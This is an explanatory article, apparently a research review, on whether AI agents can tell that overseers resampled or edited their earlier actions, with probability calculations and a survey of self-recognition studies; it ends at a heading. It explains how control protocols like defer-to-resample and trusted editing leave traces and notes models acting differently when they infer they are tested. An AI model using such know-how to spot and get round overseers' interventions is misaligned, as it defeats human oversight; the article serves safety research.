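# Whether AI agents can tell that their earlier actions were resampled or edited

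## How an agent knows what it did earlier

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it calls a tool, such as a command line or a file editor, and reads the result before deciding what to do next. The model learns about its earlier steps mainly from a written transcript, called the history, which the software running the agent stores outside the model. Whoever controls that software can change the history. Safety researchers do this to replace a suspicious action with a safer one, or to test how a model continues from an action it never took. Ordinary products do it to save space or to let a person correct a command. Whether a model can tell that its history has changed depends on what other evidence it has.

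### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the working directory and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which generates its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The response is either a final answer or a tool call, for instance to print a file. If it is a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends everything back to the model. This can repeat for hundreds of calls, until the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool call.

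In Bolin's example, after the agent prints a project's README file, the prompt contains three new items: the model's reasoning, the tool call with its exact arguments, and the text of the file. Everything before them is unchanged.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) puts the same loop into a formula and notes that almost every agent framework follows it literally. At step $t$ the model reads a context $C_t$ and samples an action $a_t$. The environment executes the action and returns an observation $o_t$. Then

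$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t),$$

where $\oplus$ stands for appending to the transcript. Now suppose that someone replaces $a_t$ with another action $a'_t$ before it runs. The environment executes the replacement and returns the replacement's result, so the next context is $C_t \oplus (a'_t, o'_t)$. The original $a_t$ does not occur in it anywhere. The model therefore cannot hold the action it reads against the action it wrote, because it has only one of them. It can only judge whether $a'_t$ is the sort of thing it would have written after $C_t$, and whether everything else it can see fits.

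### What carries over from one step to the next

A model has no record of a task apart from the transcript. Its weights do not change while it works, and the API developers use to reach it usually stores nothing between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes that API as stateless by default, meaning each request must include the full conversation. An optional beta feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes between requests, but the model still has only one transcript. The same page states that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude" and shows developers how to write their own.

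A serving system may keep the internal computation from when the model wrote its output, or it may discard that computation and process the text again, as SyFI TraceLab describes. But stored computation can be reused only with the exact text it came from.

Besides the calls and their results, the history sometimes includes the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* requires developers to pass reasoning blocks back complete and unmodified when they return a tool result, and Codex also sends earlier reasoning back, in encrypted form. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, come with a check for changes to anything before a reasoning block. If something has changed, the request fails unless the developer has opted to drop the affected blocks, in which case the model continues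 without seeing them. Anthropic added the check to stop others from extracting Claude's reasoning to train rival models, but it also means that a model continuing from a changed history may lack the reasoning that would have conflicted with the change.

The remaining source is the agent's surroundings. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main product is often the code it leaves on someone's machine. The agent can look at that code again, and developers of long-running agents depend on this. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner, Artem Bredikhin, as saying that "every new context window is amnesia" (a context window is the text a model can take in at once). The usual remedy is to have the agent write things down. In a procedure from a 2026 talk at the AI Engineer conference, the agent keeps a progress file, a list of features and a Git repository, which stores successive versions of the code.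 The agent reads the progress file at the start of each new session.

An agent's history can disagree with its files even when nobody has tampered with either. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) separates the record, which is everything the agent is shown, from the world, which is the files and database rows that its actions produced. In 1,350 runs of a benchmark in which agents fill in a grid of choices, the agents declared themselves done 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases, the world held a wrong value that a tool result had confirmed as set. So when an agent finds something unexpected in its files, an ordinary mistake of its own is always a possible explanation.

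### Resampling, editing and prefill

Resampling means discarding an action and drawing another from the same model in the same situation. Language models generate tokens partly at random, so the second draw usually differs from the first. Editing means replacing all or part of an action with text written by another model, a person or a program. A resampled action is still on-policy, meaning that the model itself produced it in that situation, while edited text is off-policy.

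A prefill is text in the model's own turn that the model did not generate. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for an unfinished final message that the model then continues, and every Claude model after the 4.5 generation rejects requests that end in one. Requests can still include invented assistant messages earlier in the conversation, which researchers often call prefills too. These matter more for agents, because a replaced action is nearly always in an earlier message by the time the model reads it.

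Two oversight schemes use such replacements. In defer-to-resample, the overseer discards an action that looks suspicious and draws a new one from the same model. In trusted editing, a more trusted and usually weaker model rewrites the action instead.

Safety tests change histories for a different reason. OpenAI researchers wanted to predict how a model would behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. The older model therefore wrote the earlier replies that appear to be the new model's own. They call this resampling too, although the new reply comes from a different model than the original did.

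Much of the editing of agents' histories has nothing to do with safety. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the software replaces the history with a shorter list of items, a step known as compaction. *Editing as Language* (2026) lets the agent itself drop or rewrite blocks of its context as it works. In one example, an agent fixes a bug, cuts its context from 41,100 tokens to 29,000, and moves on to the regression test.

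Other software intervenes before a command runs. In *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), a second model replaces proposed tool calls that a filter has judged "noisy" and writes a new thought to go with each replacement. The aim is to complete more tasks. LangChain, whose software many developers use to build agents, lets a human reviewer approve, reject or edit a call. By default, the software then adds a note to the result to tell the model that a reviewer replaced the call, but a developer can switch the note off. LangChain also advises reviewers to keep their edits small because large ones may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool several times. It gives no figures for how often that happens.

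### The cache that should be gone

Take a coding agent that has just corrected a price calculation. The test for it still fails. In its reasoning the agent concludes that the test may be picking up old results from a cache, a folder of saved intermediate results, and that it should clear the cache and run the test again. It writes a command that does both:

`rm -rf .cache && pytest test_prices.py`

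A monitor objects to the deletion, and the overseer puts another command in its place:

`python -m pytest test_prices.py -v`

The software runs this second command. The test fails as before, and the software adds the failure message to the history. At its next step, the model reads its own reasoning about clearing the cache, then a command that only reruns the test, then the failure message.

The agent could now notice up to three signs that its action was changed. The wording may be unusual, for example if the agent typed plain `pytest` in all its earlier steps and this command is a longer form with an extra flag. The reasoning also describes two operations, but the command performs only one. And if the agent lists the project's files, it will find the cache still there.

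None of these clues proves that anyone intervened. Models vary their phrasing from one sample to the next, and they sometimes plan two things and do one. A cache can reappear because the test run recreated it. The clues also depend on how the overseer made the change. If the overseer had resampled the reasoning along with the command, the two would match. If the software had dropped the reasoning from the history, the model would see only an ordinary test run.

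The leftover cache is a weaker clue than it may seem. The history accurately records the command that ran, and that command deleted nothing. The cache therefore contradicts only the agent's plan, and it is puzzling only if the agent assumes the plan was carried out. If somebody had instead let the original command run and rewritten the history afterwards, the history would contradict the actual state of the system, because the cache would be gone with no recorded command to account for it.

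### Detection, resistance and spontaneous flagging

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three behaviours that could count as "noticing". Detection means that the model says, when asked, that a message was not its own. Resistance means that it moves back towards what it would normally say or do, whether or not it says the text is foreign. Spontaneous flagging means that it mentions tampering without being asked.

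In the cache example, an agent shows detection if it answers "no" when asked whether it wrote the rerun command. It shows resistance if it issues a new command to clear the cache without comment. It shows spontaneous flagging if it stops to write that the command in its history does not look like its own.

A single score for all of this would mislead, because each kind of evidence has its own weakness. Resistance, for example, may not show recognition. The agent that clears the cache on its second attempt may have seen only that the job was half done, without recognising that anything had been changed. Altered histories also change behaviour through their content alone. Pakhomov and colleagues took agents that had committed a wrong value to the grid and rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have set the correct one, but left the wrong value in place. The share of the next few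 targets that the agents got right fell from 50% to 44%. The experiment didn't measure whether the agents suspected anything, and the drop can be explained without suspicion.

Asking a model whether its earlier output was altered also prompts it to look for alterations. In one experiment from *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), the instructions tell the model that there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the beginning of its response, list signs to look for, such as an abrupt change of style, and require a verdict. Doing well under those conditions shows that a model can find the signs when told to look, but not that it would have looked without being told. A detection test also needs unaltered messages for comparison, because a model that called every message altered would catch every replacement.

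Checking whether a model flags a change without being asked avoids the leading question and comes closest to ordinary use. But if the model says nothing, it may not have noticed the change, or it may have noticed and continued with the task because nobody asked.

### Why recognition matters

Researchers who alter a model's history nearly always want to learn from what the model does next, and they assume that it takes the history as its own. Suppose a test places a model in the middle of a misdeed that it never began, and the model stops. This is reassuring if the model stopped because it rejects the misdeed, but if it stopped because it could tell that the earlier steps were planted, the test shows very little about what it would do after starting the misdeed itself. Williams and colleagues point out more generally that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and then behave differently,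 which can distort a developer's estimate of the risks. A model could infer this from a history that doesn't read as its own. The same concern applies to oversight, because overseers want to know how an agent behaves after one of its actions is replaced and would be misled if it behaved differently because it recognised the replacement.

The size of the distortion has to be measured, and it is not necessarily large. Williams and colleagues tested how much their forecasts suffered from using conversations with an older model. They had GPT-5.4 continue users' conversations with GPT-5.2 and users' conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, then compared how often it misbehaved. The difference was modest. The worst forecast in the study was off by a factor of 21, mostly because the simulated environment did not match the real one. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been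 a factor of about 2.5. These results are reassuring for this kind of test, but the conversations were ordinary chats, and the two models are closely related and probably write similar replies. The results may not apply to an agent that finds a command it did not write directly after its own reasoning.

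## How different a resampled or edited action is from the original

A replacement is evidence of tampering only to the extent that it differs from what the model would have done anyway. For resampling, the largest possible difference is easy to calculate and usually small. If an overseer rejects two actions in a hundred, the rest look almost exactly like the model's ordinary behaviour. The evidence becomes substantial when the model was nearly certain to take the action the overseer rejected. Text written by another author can provide much more evidence than resampling.

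### Resampling until an action passes

At any step, the model has some probability of taking each possible action. Call this distribution $p$. The overseer has a rule for rejecting actions, and $e$ is the total probability that $p$ gives to the actions it rejects. If the overseer keeps drawing until an action passes, the rejected actions disappear and the others keep their proportions. The new probability of each accepted action is

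$$q(a) = \frac{p(a)}{1-e}.$$

In a hypothetical example, an agent whose test has just failed reruns the test 60% of the time, opens the source file 38% of the time and deletes the cache 2% of the time. The overseer rejects only the deletion, so $e = 0.02$. After resampling, the agent reruns the test 61.2% of the time and opens the file 38.8% of the time.

One measure of the change is the total variation distance (TV). *TVP* (Sharma, 2026) defines it as half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the example, the probability of the deletion falls by 0.02 and the probabilities of the other two actions rise by a total of 0.02, so the TV is half of 0.04, or 0.02. The accepted actions always gain exactly as much probability as the rejected ones lose, so the TV between $p$ and $q$ is $e$ for any $p$.

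The other measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if an overseer is filtering the agent's actions than if nobody is. For any accepted action the model finds in its history, the ratio is $1/(1-e)$, or about 1.02 here, regardless of the action's length.

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions limits how accurately any detector can tell them apart. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard result that a detector's false-alarm rate and miss rate add up to at least $1 - \mathrm{TV}$. A detector that compares likelihoods reaches this limit. The paper applies the result to human and machine writing, but it holds for any two distributions. If half of the actions come from a filtered agent and half from an unfiltered one, the best possible accuracy is $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$.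 With $e = 0.02$, that is 51%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even if the agent knows that an overseer is present, it can't tell from an action alone whether that action is a replacement. Actions that passed the first time and actions that the overseer drew after a rejection both follow $q$, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The agent knows only that about 2% of the actions in its history are replacements.

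### Fifty steps

Agents take many steps, and small differences might add up. Suppose that the model has a 2% chance of proposing a rejectable action at each of 50 steps, regardless of what happened before. Without an overseer, it gets through all 50 steps without such an action with probability $0.98^{50}$, or about 0.36. The total variation distance between filtered and unfiltered histories is the remainder:

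$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

The best possible accuracy rises to 82%, mostly because many unfiltered histories can be recognised with certainty. About 64% of them contain at least one action that the overseer would have rejected, which proves that this overseer did not filter the history. The other 36% contain no such action, and neither does any filtered history, so a clean history has a likelihood ratio of only $1/0.98^{50}$, or about 2.75, in favour of filtering.

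If the model starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that it is being filtered, the odds are 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, 50 steps without a rejectable action multiply those odds by 2.75, which raises the probability to about 2.7%. The model should still think that it is probably not being filtered. It would need about 230 such steps to reach even odds.

### When the model was nearly certain to act otherwise

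Even if $e$ averages 2%, it can be much higher at single steps. In the cache example, the agent had already concluded in its reasoning that it should clear the cache. Suppose it then had a 95% chance of writing a command that deletes the folder. If the overseer keeps the reasoning and resamples only the command, $e$ is 0.95 and the likelihood ratio is 20. One such step raises a 1% prior to about 17%. Two such steps would give a combined ratio of 400 and raise it to about 80%.

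The ratio would be far lower if the overseer had resampled the reasoning too. Then $e$ would be the probability, before the agent begins to reason, that it will delete the cache. If $e$ were 20%, the ratio would be only 1.25. How much evidence a replaced command leaves therefore depends on how far back the overseer started resampling, even if the command is the same.

### What the model would have to know

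These figures are upper limits, because reaching them would require a model to have access to its own probabilities, and there is some evidence that models cannot report them. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) measured the probabilities that 21 open models gave to pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and also asked each model which sentence was better. If a model had special access to its own probabilities, its answers should have matched them better than they matched those of a near-twin, such as the same model trained from a different random start. They found no such advantage, either in grammar or in a second test on predicting words. The models were older and had no special training for the task. The experiment also tested only the models' answers, so a model's probabilities might still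 affect its behaviour in ways that it cannot report.

The model would also have to know which actions the overseer rejects to work out $e$. Real overseers may be less consistent than the one in the calculation, which further weakens the evidence. For the same overall $e$, the ratio cannot exceed $1/(1-e)$ if the overseer rejects a given action only some of the time. If the overseer allows only one retry and accepts the second action whatever it is, the ratio is at most $1 + e$. When $e$ is 0.95, this lowers the ratio from 20 to at most 1.95.

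One assumption in the calculation works in the other direction, namely that the overseer draws replacements with the same settings as the original, including the amount of randomness. Different settings could leave an extra trace, though probably a faint one. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell apart texts one model had produced with different sampling methods. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 50% to 60%, where chance was 50%.

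### The limit on AUROC

Studies of detection often report AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random altered item as more suspicious than a random unaltered one. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector and any two distributions,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

An AUROC of 0.9 therefore requires a total variation distance of at least 0.55. For one resampled step with $e = 0.02$, the AUROC can be at most 0.52. For 50 such steps, it can be at most 0.93, which seems to make a good detector possible.

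Sadasivan and colleagues show that some pairs of distributions reach this bound, but resampling does not. A high AUROC requires a detector to rank some items as more suspicious than others, and here every accepted history has the same likelihood ratio, so the detector cannot rank them. It can identify the 64% of unfiltered histories that contain a rejectable action, but must guess about all other histories. The best AUROC is therefore $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, or 0.82 for the 50 steps.

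### Choosing the best of several samples

An overseer could also draw $n$ actions at every step and keep the one that a monitor rates safest. This form of best-of-$n$ sampling changes the distribution of the agent's actions even when none of the $n$ actions is suspicious.

The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the actions come from the altered distribution. For resampling until acceptance it is simply $-\log(1-e)$, or about 0.02 nats when $e$ is 0.02 and 3.0 nats when $e$ is 0.95 (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give). For best-of-$n$, many papers had used the formula

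$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As $n$ grows, the model produces the better output almost every time, but that output is never more than twice as probable as before. The true divergence therefore stays below $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

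The formula is close to exact when each output is so improbable that the $n$ samples almost never include a repeat. This condition probably fits an agent that writes a whole file better than one that chooses between a few short commands. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved the same bound under weaker assumptions and added one for total variation.

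The likelihood ratio for a single step also cannot exceed $n$. The overseer can keep an action only if it appears among the $n$ samples, and the probability of that is at most $n$ times the action's original probability.

| Samples per step | KL divergence, at most (nats) | Total variation, at most | Likelihood ratio, at most | A 1% prior rises to, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.0% |
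| 4 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 4 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 10 | 9.2% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.95 | 100 | 50% |

Even choosing between two samples at every step could leave more evidence over a long task than occasionally rejecting a bad action. At 0.19 nats per step, 50 steps come to about 9.7 nats, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of nearly 16,000. This total is an upper bound on the average evidence, and the model would need to know how the monitor ranks the candidates to use it.

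### Text by another author

Text from another source can leave no evidence of its origin. Many systems generate text faster with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. Sharma explains that the chance of acceptance is one minus the total variation distance between the two models' predictions, and that after a rejection the system draws a substitute from a distribution that corrects for the difference. The finished text follows the larger model's distribution exactly, so no test could distinguish it from text the larger model had written alone.

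Ordinary editing makes no such correction. The editor, whether a person or a more trusted model, has its own distribution $r$, and the likelihood ratio of an edited action is the product of the ratios $r/p$ for its tokens. The logarithms of these ratios add up, so a slight difference in habits becomes strong evidence if the text is long enough. Suppose that each token of the editor's text gives an average of 0.05 nats of evidence that the editor wrote it rather than the model. A 20-token command then gives 1 nat, a typical ratio of about 2.7. A 200-token script gives 10 nats, a typical ratio of about 22,000, which raises a 1% prior probability of editing to 99.6%. If the overseer had resampled the same script with $e = 0.02$, the ratio would have been 1.02.

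That per-token figure may be low. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated the divergence between many open models in bits per byte of text. It was around 0.1 between copies of one small model trained from different random starts. The median was 0.40 between a model and its fine-tuned version, 0.95 between models of the same type and 2.2 between models of any type. At four bytes per token, even 0.1 bits per byte is nearly 0.3 nats per token. But these estimates use the probabilities that models gave to a fixed set of existing texts, not to text that the models wrote, so the order of the values is more likely to carry over to agents' commands than their exact size.

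Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of two models wrote a chat answer. For any two of five leading models of 2024, the classifiers were right at least 97% of the time. For pairs of different-sized models in the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy was between 63% and 86%, so an editor closely related to the agent would probably leave less evidence than an unrelated one. Accuracy also rose with the length of the text, up to about 256 tokens. Each classifier was trained on 10,000 answers per model, so an agent may detect much less than the classifiers did.

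For edited actions, the ratio also has no ceiling like the one for resampling, because an editor can write something that the model would almost never have written. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) measured the probability that two small Qwen3 models gave their first choice for the next token. Half of the time, the larger model gave it about 99% or more. If an editor is certain to write a particular different token at such a point, the model had at most about a 1% chance of writing that token, so the ratio is at least about 100. A token is evidence of editing only if the editor was more likely than the model to write it, since ordinary sampling also produces unlikely tokens. The larger model's first choice had an average probability of 87%, so sampling would pick something else about 26 times in 200 tokens.

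Text by the same model can also be foreign, because what matters is how likely the model is to write it in that exact situation. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into models' reasoning in a scenario about blackmail and checked whether they affected the text that followed. They found no effect for 26% of sentences from other models, 28% of sentences from the same model in a different run, and 11% of sentences the model had generated at that very point. Macar and colleagues add that the foreign sentences often did not fit the surrounding reasoning. Ignoring a sentence does not show that the model recognised it as foreign, but taking sentences from the model's other runs clearly did not make them fit in.

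### False alarms

How much to trust a detector also depends on how rare replacements are. Suppose 1% of actions are replaced, and a detector flags 50% of the replaced actions and 2% of the others. These rates are illustrative, and models' actual rates vary when researchers ask them to detect replacements. Out of 10,000 actions, the detector would correctly flag 50 of the 100 replaced ones and wrongly flag 198 of the 9,900 others. Only 50 of its 248 alarms, or about 20%, would be correct.

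In a test where half of the actions are replacements, 96% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A detector can therefore do well on such a balanced test even if most of its alarms in ordinary use are false. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.2% would make about 72% of the alarms in ordinary use correct. Even a correct alarm may not mean that an overseer changed the action, since ordinary software also alters histories.

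For resampled actions, the likelihood ratio also limits the detection rate. No action is more than $1/(1-e)$ times as common in filtered histories as in unfiltered ones, so the detection rate can be at most $1/(1-e)$ times the false-alarm rate. With $e = 0.02$ and 2% false alarms, a detector that looks at one action at a time can catch no more than 2.04% of replacements. The detector in the example, whose detection rate is 25 times its false-alarm rate, could perform that well on resampled actions only if the model had at least a 96% chance of doing something the overseer rejects.

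## Whether models recognise their own writing

Text by another author usually contains evidence of its origin, but that evidence matters only if the agent can use it. Researchers have mostly studied this ability in a simpler setting than an agent's history. They ask a model whether it wrote a given text, such as a summary or a short program, with only the text to go on. The results vary widely, and much of the variation comes from how researchers set up the test.

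### The early disagreement

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models summarise news articles and then identify their own summaries. They used two formats that later studies have copied. In the pairwise format, the model is given its own text and one from another source, and picks the one it wrote. In the individual format, it is given one text and answers whether it wrote it. Without any training for the task, GPT-4 reached 73.5% accuracy, much better than two weaker models. All three were best at telling their own summaries from human ones.

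The models also showed self-preference, meaning they rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned models to recognise their own text, self-preference increased along with recognition.

Later that year, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) came to a different conclusion in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*. They based their test on the security questions that companies use to check a customer's identity. Each of ten models wrote 500 questions whose answers were supposed to help it recognise itself. All ten answered a sample of these questions without being told what they were for. Each model was then shown a question with two, three or five answers and tried to pick its own. The researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer, and they varied the order of the answers because some models strongly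 favour the first or last option.

A few models identified their own answers to certain questions more than 90% of the time, often because they had opened with a characteristic phrase, refused to answer or used unusual formatting. But no question enabled most models to recognise their own answers, and models did no better on questions they had written themselves. They fairly consistently picked the answers of stronger models, so strong models seemed to recognise their own answers while weak ones scored below chance. The pattern was much the same when the researchers asked models which answer they preferred.

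Many of the security questions asked for something arbitrary, such as an invented entity with three powers. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model aware of its own probabilities could probably pick out its own answer to such a question. The models' poor results fit the evidence from Song and colleagues that models cannot report those probabilities.

### What a correct answer can mean

A model might pick out its own text by recognising its style, by detecting that two texts differ and guessing correctly which is its own, or by choosing the better text when that text happens to be its own.

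Which edits an agent could detect depends on how it recognises its own writing. Only a model that can recognise its own style could identify a single command it didn't write when that command is as good as its own. A model that only detects differences needs something to compare the command with. A model that judges by quality would mistake its own errors for someone else's work and accept a skilled editor's work as its own.

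St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, measured how much text quality affects self-recognition. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code, and compared the models' strength using ratings from public votes on chatbots' answers. In the pairwise format, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which a model's rating exceeded the other author's. Models that more often claimed their own text also more often judged it better. This relationship accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation between models, depending on the type of text.

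Quality does not fully explain the models' accuracy, however. St. Amand and colleagues also estimated how well each model would recognise its own writing against that of an equally rated author. The average was 60% for pairs and 54% for single texts. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on single texts, at 62%, compared with 72% on pairs. Qwen 3.0 80B fell from 78% on pairs to 51% on single texts, which suggests that it relied on comparing the two texts. These estimates do not control for length or correctness, so they may still overstate how well models recognise their own style.

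### A chat model and its base model

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, tried to rule out other explanations for apparent self-recognition in one small open model. When shown pairs of texts, the model could tell its own from human text on all four datasets, and usually from other models' text. But its own texts were often longer. When the researchers cut all texts to the same length, the model lost most or all of its ability to tell its writing from that of other chat models. It could still tell its writing from human writing, though usually less well.

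They then tested the base model, the version not yet trained to be an assistant, and it failed in both formats. In the individual format, the researchers counted how often a model gave a higher probability of "yes" to its own text than to a human's. The chat model did so 57% and 61% of the time on two sets of news summaries and 66% of the time on continuations of existing texts. Its 52% on the fourth dataset was indistinguishable from chance. The base model scored between 48.5% and 50.3% on all four.

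The base model's answers depended on the texts' length, but it attributed the longer ones to someone else when they were its own. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model probably learned what its output looks like during its later training. Their measure favours the model because it compares the model's answers about two texts, whereas an agent judging one command would also have to set a threshold for suspicion.

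A model could instead recognise its own text by how predictable the text is to it. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to the words in a text. On the continuations, the chat model's own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs, so always choosing the lower-perplexity text would have given a nearly perfect score. But the model's choices were almost unrelated to perplexity, with a correlation of −0.04 on that dataset and at most 0.16 in any comparison.

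### A direction for claiming authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery also examined the chat model's internal states. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. They calculated the average difference between the model's states for its own texts and for human ones, using 290 pairs of texts whose authors it had identified correctly. This average difference is a direction in the space of possible states.

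Adding the direction around the fifteenth layer while the model answered could make it claim to have written every text in the test, whoever had written it. Subtracting the direction made the model deny writing any of them. In one example, the researchers asked who had written a news article about election lawsuits. The model normally guessed a journalist, but with the direction added it answered, "I think that I wrote this!"

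Removing the direction lowered the share of texts the model claimed as its own from about 50% to under 30%, and had no effect on its answers to unrelated questions. This suggests that the model normally uses the direction when it judges authorship. Adding the direction only while the model read a text, and not while it answered, could also change whether it took the text to be its own.

The direction is only a rough marker of the model's writing, and seems to separate typical assistant prose from everything else. The texts that matched it best were cheerful and conversational, and those that matched it worst were unpleasant or technical. A terse shell command is more like the technical texts, so the model might fail to recognise one it had written. Ackerman and Panickssery did not test commands.

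### Single texts and rewritten stories

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 2,000 texts that those models had written. Half of the texts were about 100 words long and half about 500. When the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their choices were GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts.

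The models' reasoning often linked good writing with those two families. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because of a "not merely X but Y" construction. The text came from Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model in the study.

Bai and colleagues also asked each model whether it had written a given text. Average accuracy was 82% for the short texts and 72% for the long ones. Other models had written 90% of the texts, so always answering "no" would score 90%. The researchers treat lower scores as failure, but a model with some ability to recognise its own writing could also score below 90%. For example, a model that says "yes" to 30% of its own texts and 12% of the others would be 82% accurate, even though it is two and a half times as likely to claim a text it wrote as one it didn't.

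Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. It averages a model's accuracy on its own texts and its accuracy on texts it didn't write, so guessing and always answering "no" both score 50%. The model in the example would score 59%. The yes-or-no results are therefore consistent with a weak ability to recognise single texts.

The results could also reflect a reluctance to claim authorship. In one case GPT-5 leaned towards "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". Bai and colleagues note that developers may have trained commercial models to avoid such claims.

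*Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to the editing of an agent's actions. It used six models and 36,000 stories. One model wrote a story, the same model or another rewrote part of it, and the first model had to find the rewritten part. The models did better than chance, but their success depended heavily on which model wrote the story and which rewrote it. Changes were harder to find in longer stories and when they came near the beginning or end.

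The rest of the story gave the author a sample of its own style, much as an agent's history does. But the author may have found the passage because it stood out from the surrounding text, which it could do without recognising its own style. The author also had to locate a change rather than decide whether there was one, so the task does not measure how often a model would suspect an unchanged story.

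### Code

Agents mostly write code and commands, and the evidence that models recognise their own work of this kind is weak. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, had five models solve short Python problems from three benchmarks, then showed each model one solution at a time and asked whether it had written it. Balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58% for every model on every benchmark, where guessing would give 50%. The models differed much more in how often they claimed authorship. GPT-5 never said "yes" in 1,668 attempts, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash said it between 58% and 97% of the time. Grok had the highest balanced accuracy, 58%, on a benchmark where it claimed 89% of its own solutions and 72% of other models' solutions.

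When given its own code and Grok's, GPT-5 correctly picked its own 82% of the time, but DeepSeek-V3 was right only about 30% of the time against each of its three opponents. Most models seem to have picked the longer and better documented solution as their own. Across 14 pairings, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was the longer one. Always choosing the longer solution would have raised GPT-5's accuracy against Grok to 97.5%.

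Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, descriptions and type annotations from the code and renamed local variables, without changing what the programs did. GPT-5's score against Grok fell from 82% to 45%. A classifier trained on the stripped code still picked out GPT-5's solutions in 93% to 96% of pairs. The code still contained plenty of evidence about its author, but the models' answers did not reflect it.

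Models can also tell two styles apart and still attribute each to the wrong model. When asked which of two solutions Claude Opus 4.6 had written, GPT-5.3-Codex was right only 7.8% of the time. It usually chose the documented solution. That would have worked for Claude Haiku 4.5, which nearly always documents its functions, but Opus 4.6 almost never did so in this test.

Most of the models that judged their own code were small or fast versions, so stronger models may do better. St. Amand and colleagues found that higher-rated models were generally better at recognising their own text, although part of that advantage came from choosing the better text.

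### Self-preference as indirect evidence

If a model favours its own text when nobody has asked who wrote it, it may have recognised the text without prompting. Self-preference could therefore serve as an indirect test of recognition, but later work has found other explanations for most self-preference.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) re-examines four well-known studies, replacing the judge's own incorrect answer with one from a different model as a control. The judge then has no answer of its own to favour, so any remaining preference for the wrong answer must have another cause, such as uncertainty about a hard question. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference the studies had measured. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes another proposed cause, that judges favour text they find predictable. A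 model could do that without knowing who wrote the text.

Barkhordar and Thapa found one clear case of a model favouring its own code. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred its own solutions to DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while Gemini, judging the same pairs, preferred Haiku's 63% of the time. Haiku's extra preference for its own work disappeared when they stripped the code.

Beliefs about authorship can still affect preferences. St. Amand and colleagues trained a small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 20B, to claim text by a Qwen model as its own. When the trained model ranked several models' answers, it placed Qwen's an average of 1.14 places higher than it had before the training. But a preference for a text alone is poor evidence that a model believes it wrote that text.

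### From whole texts to a short command

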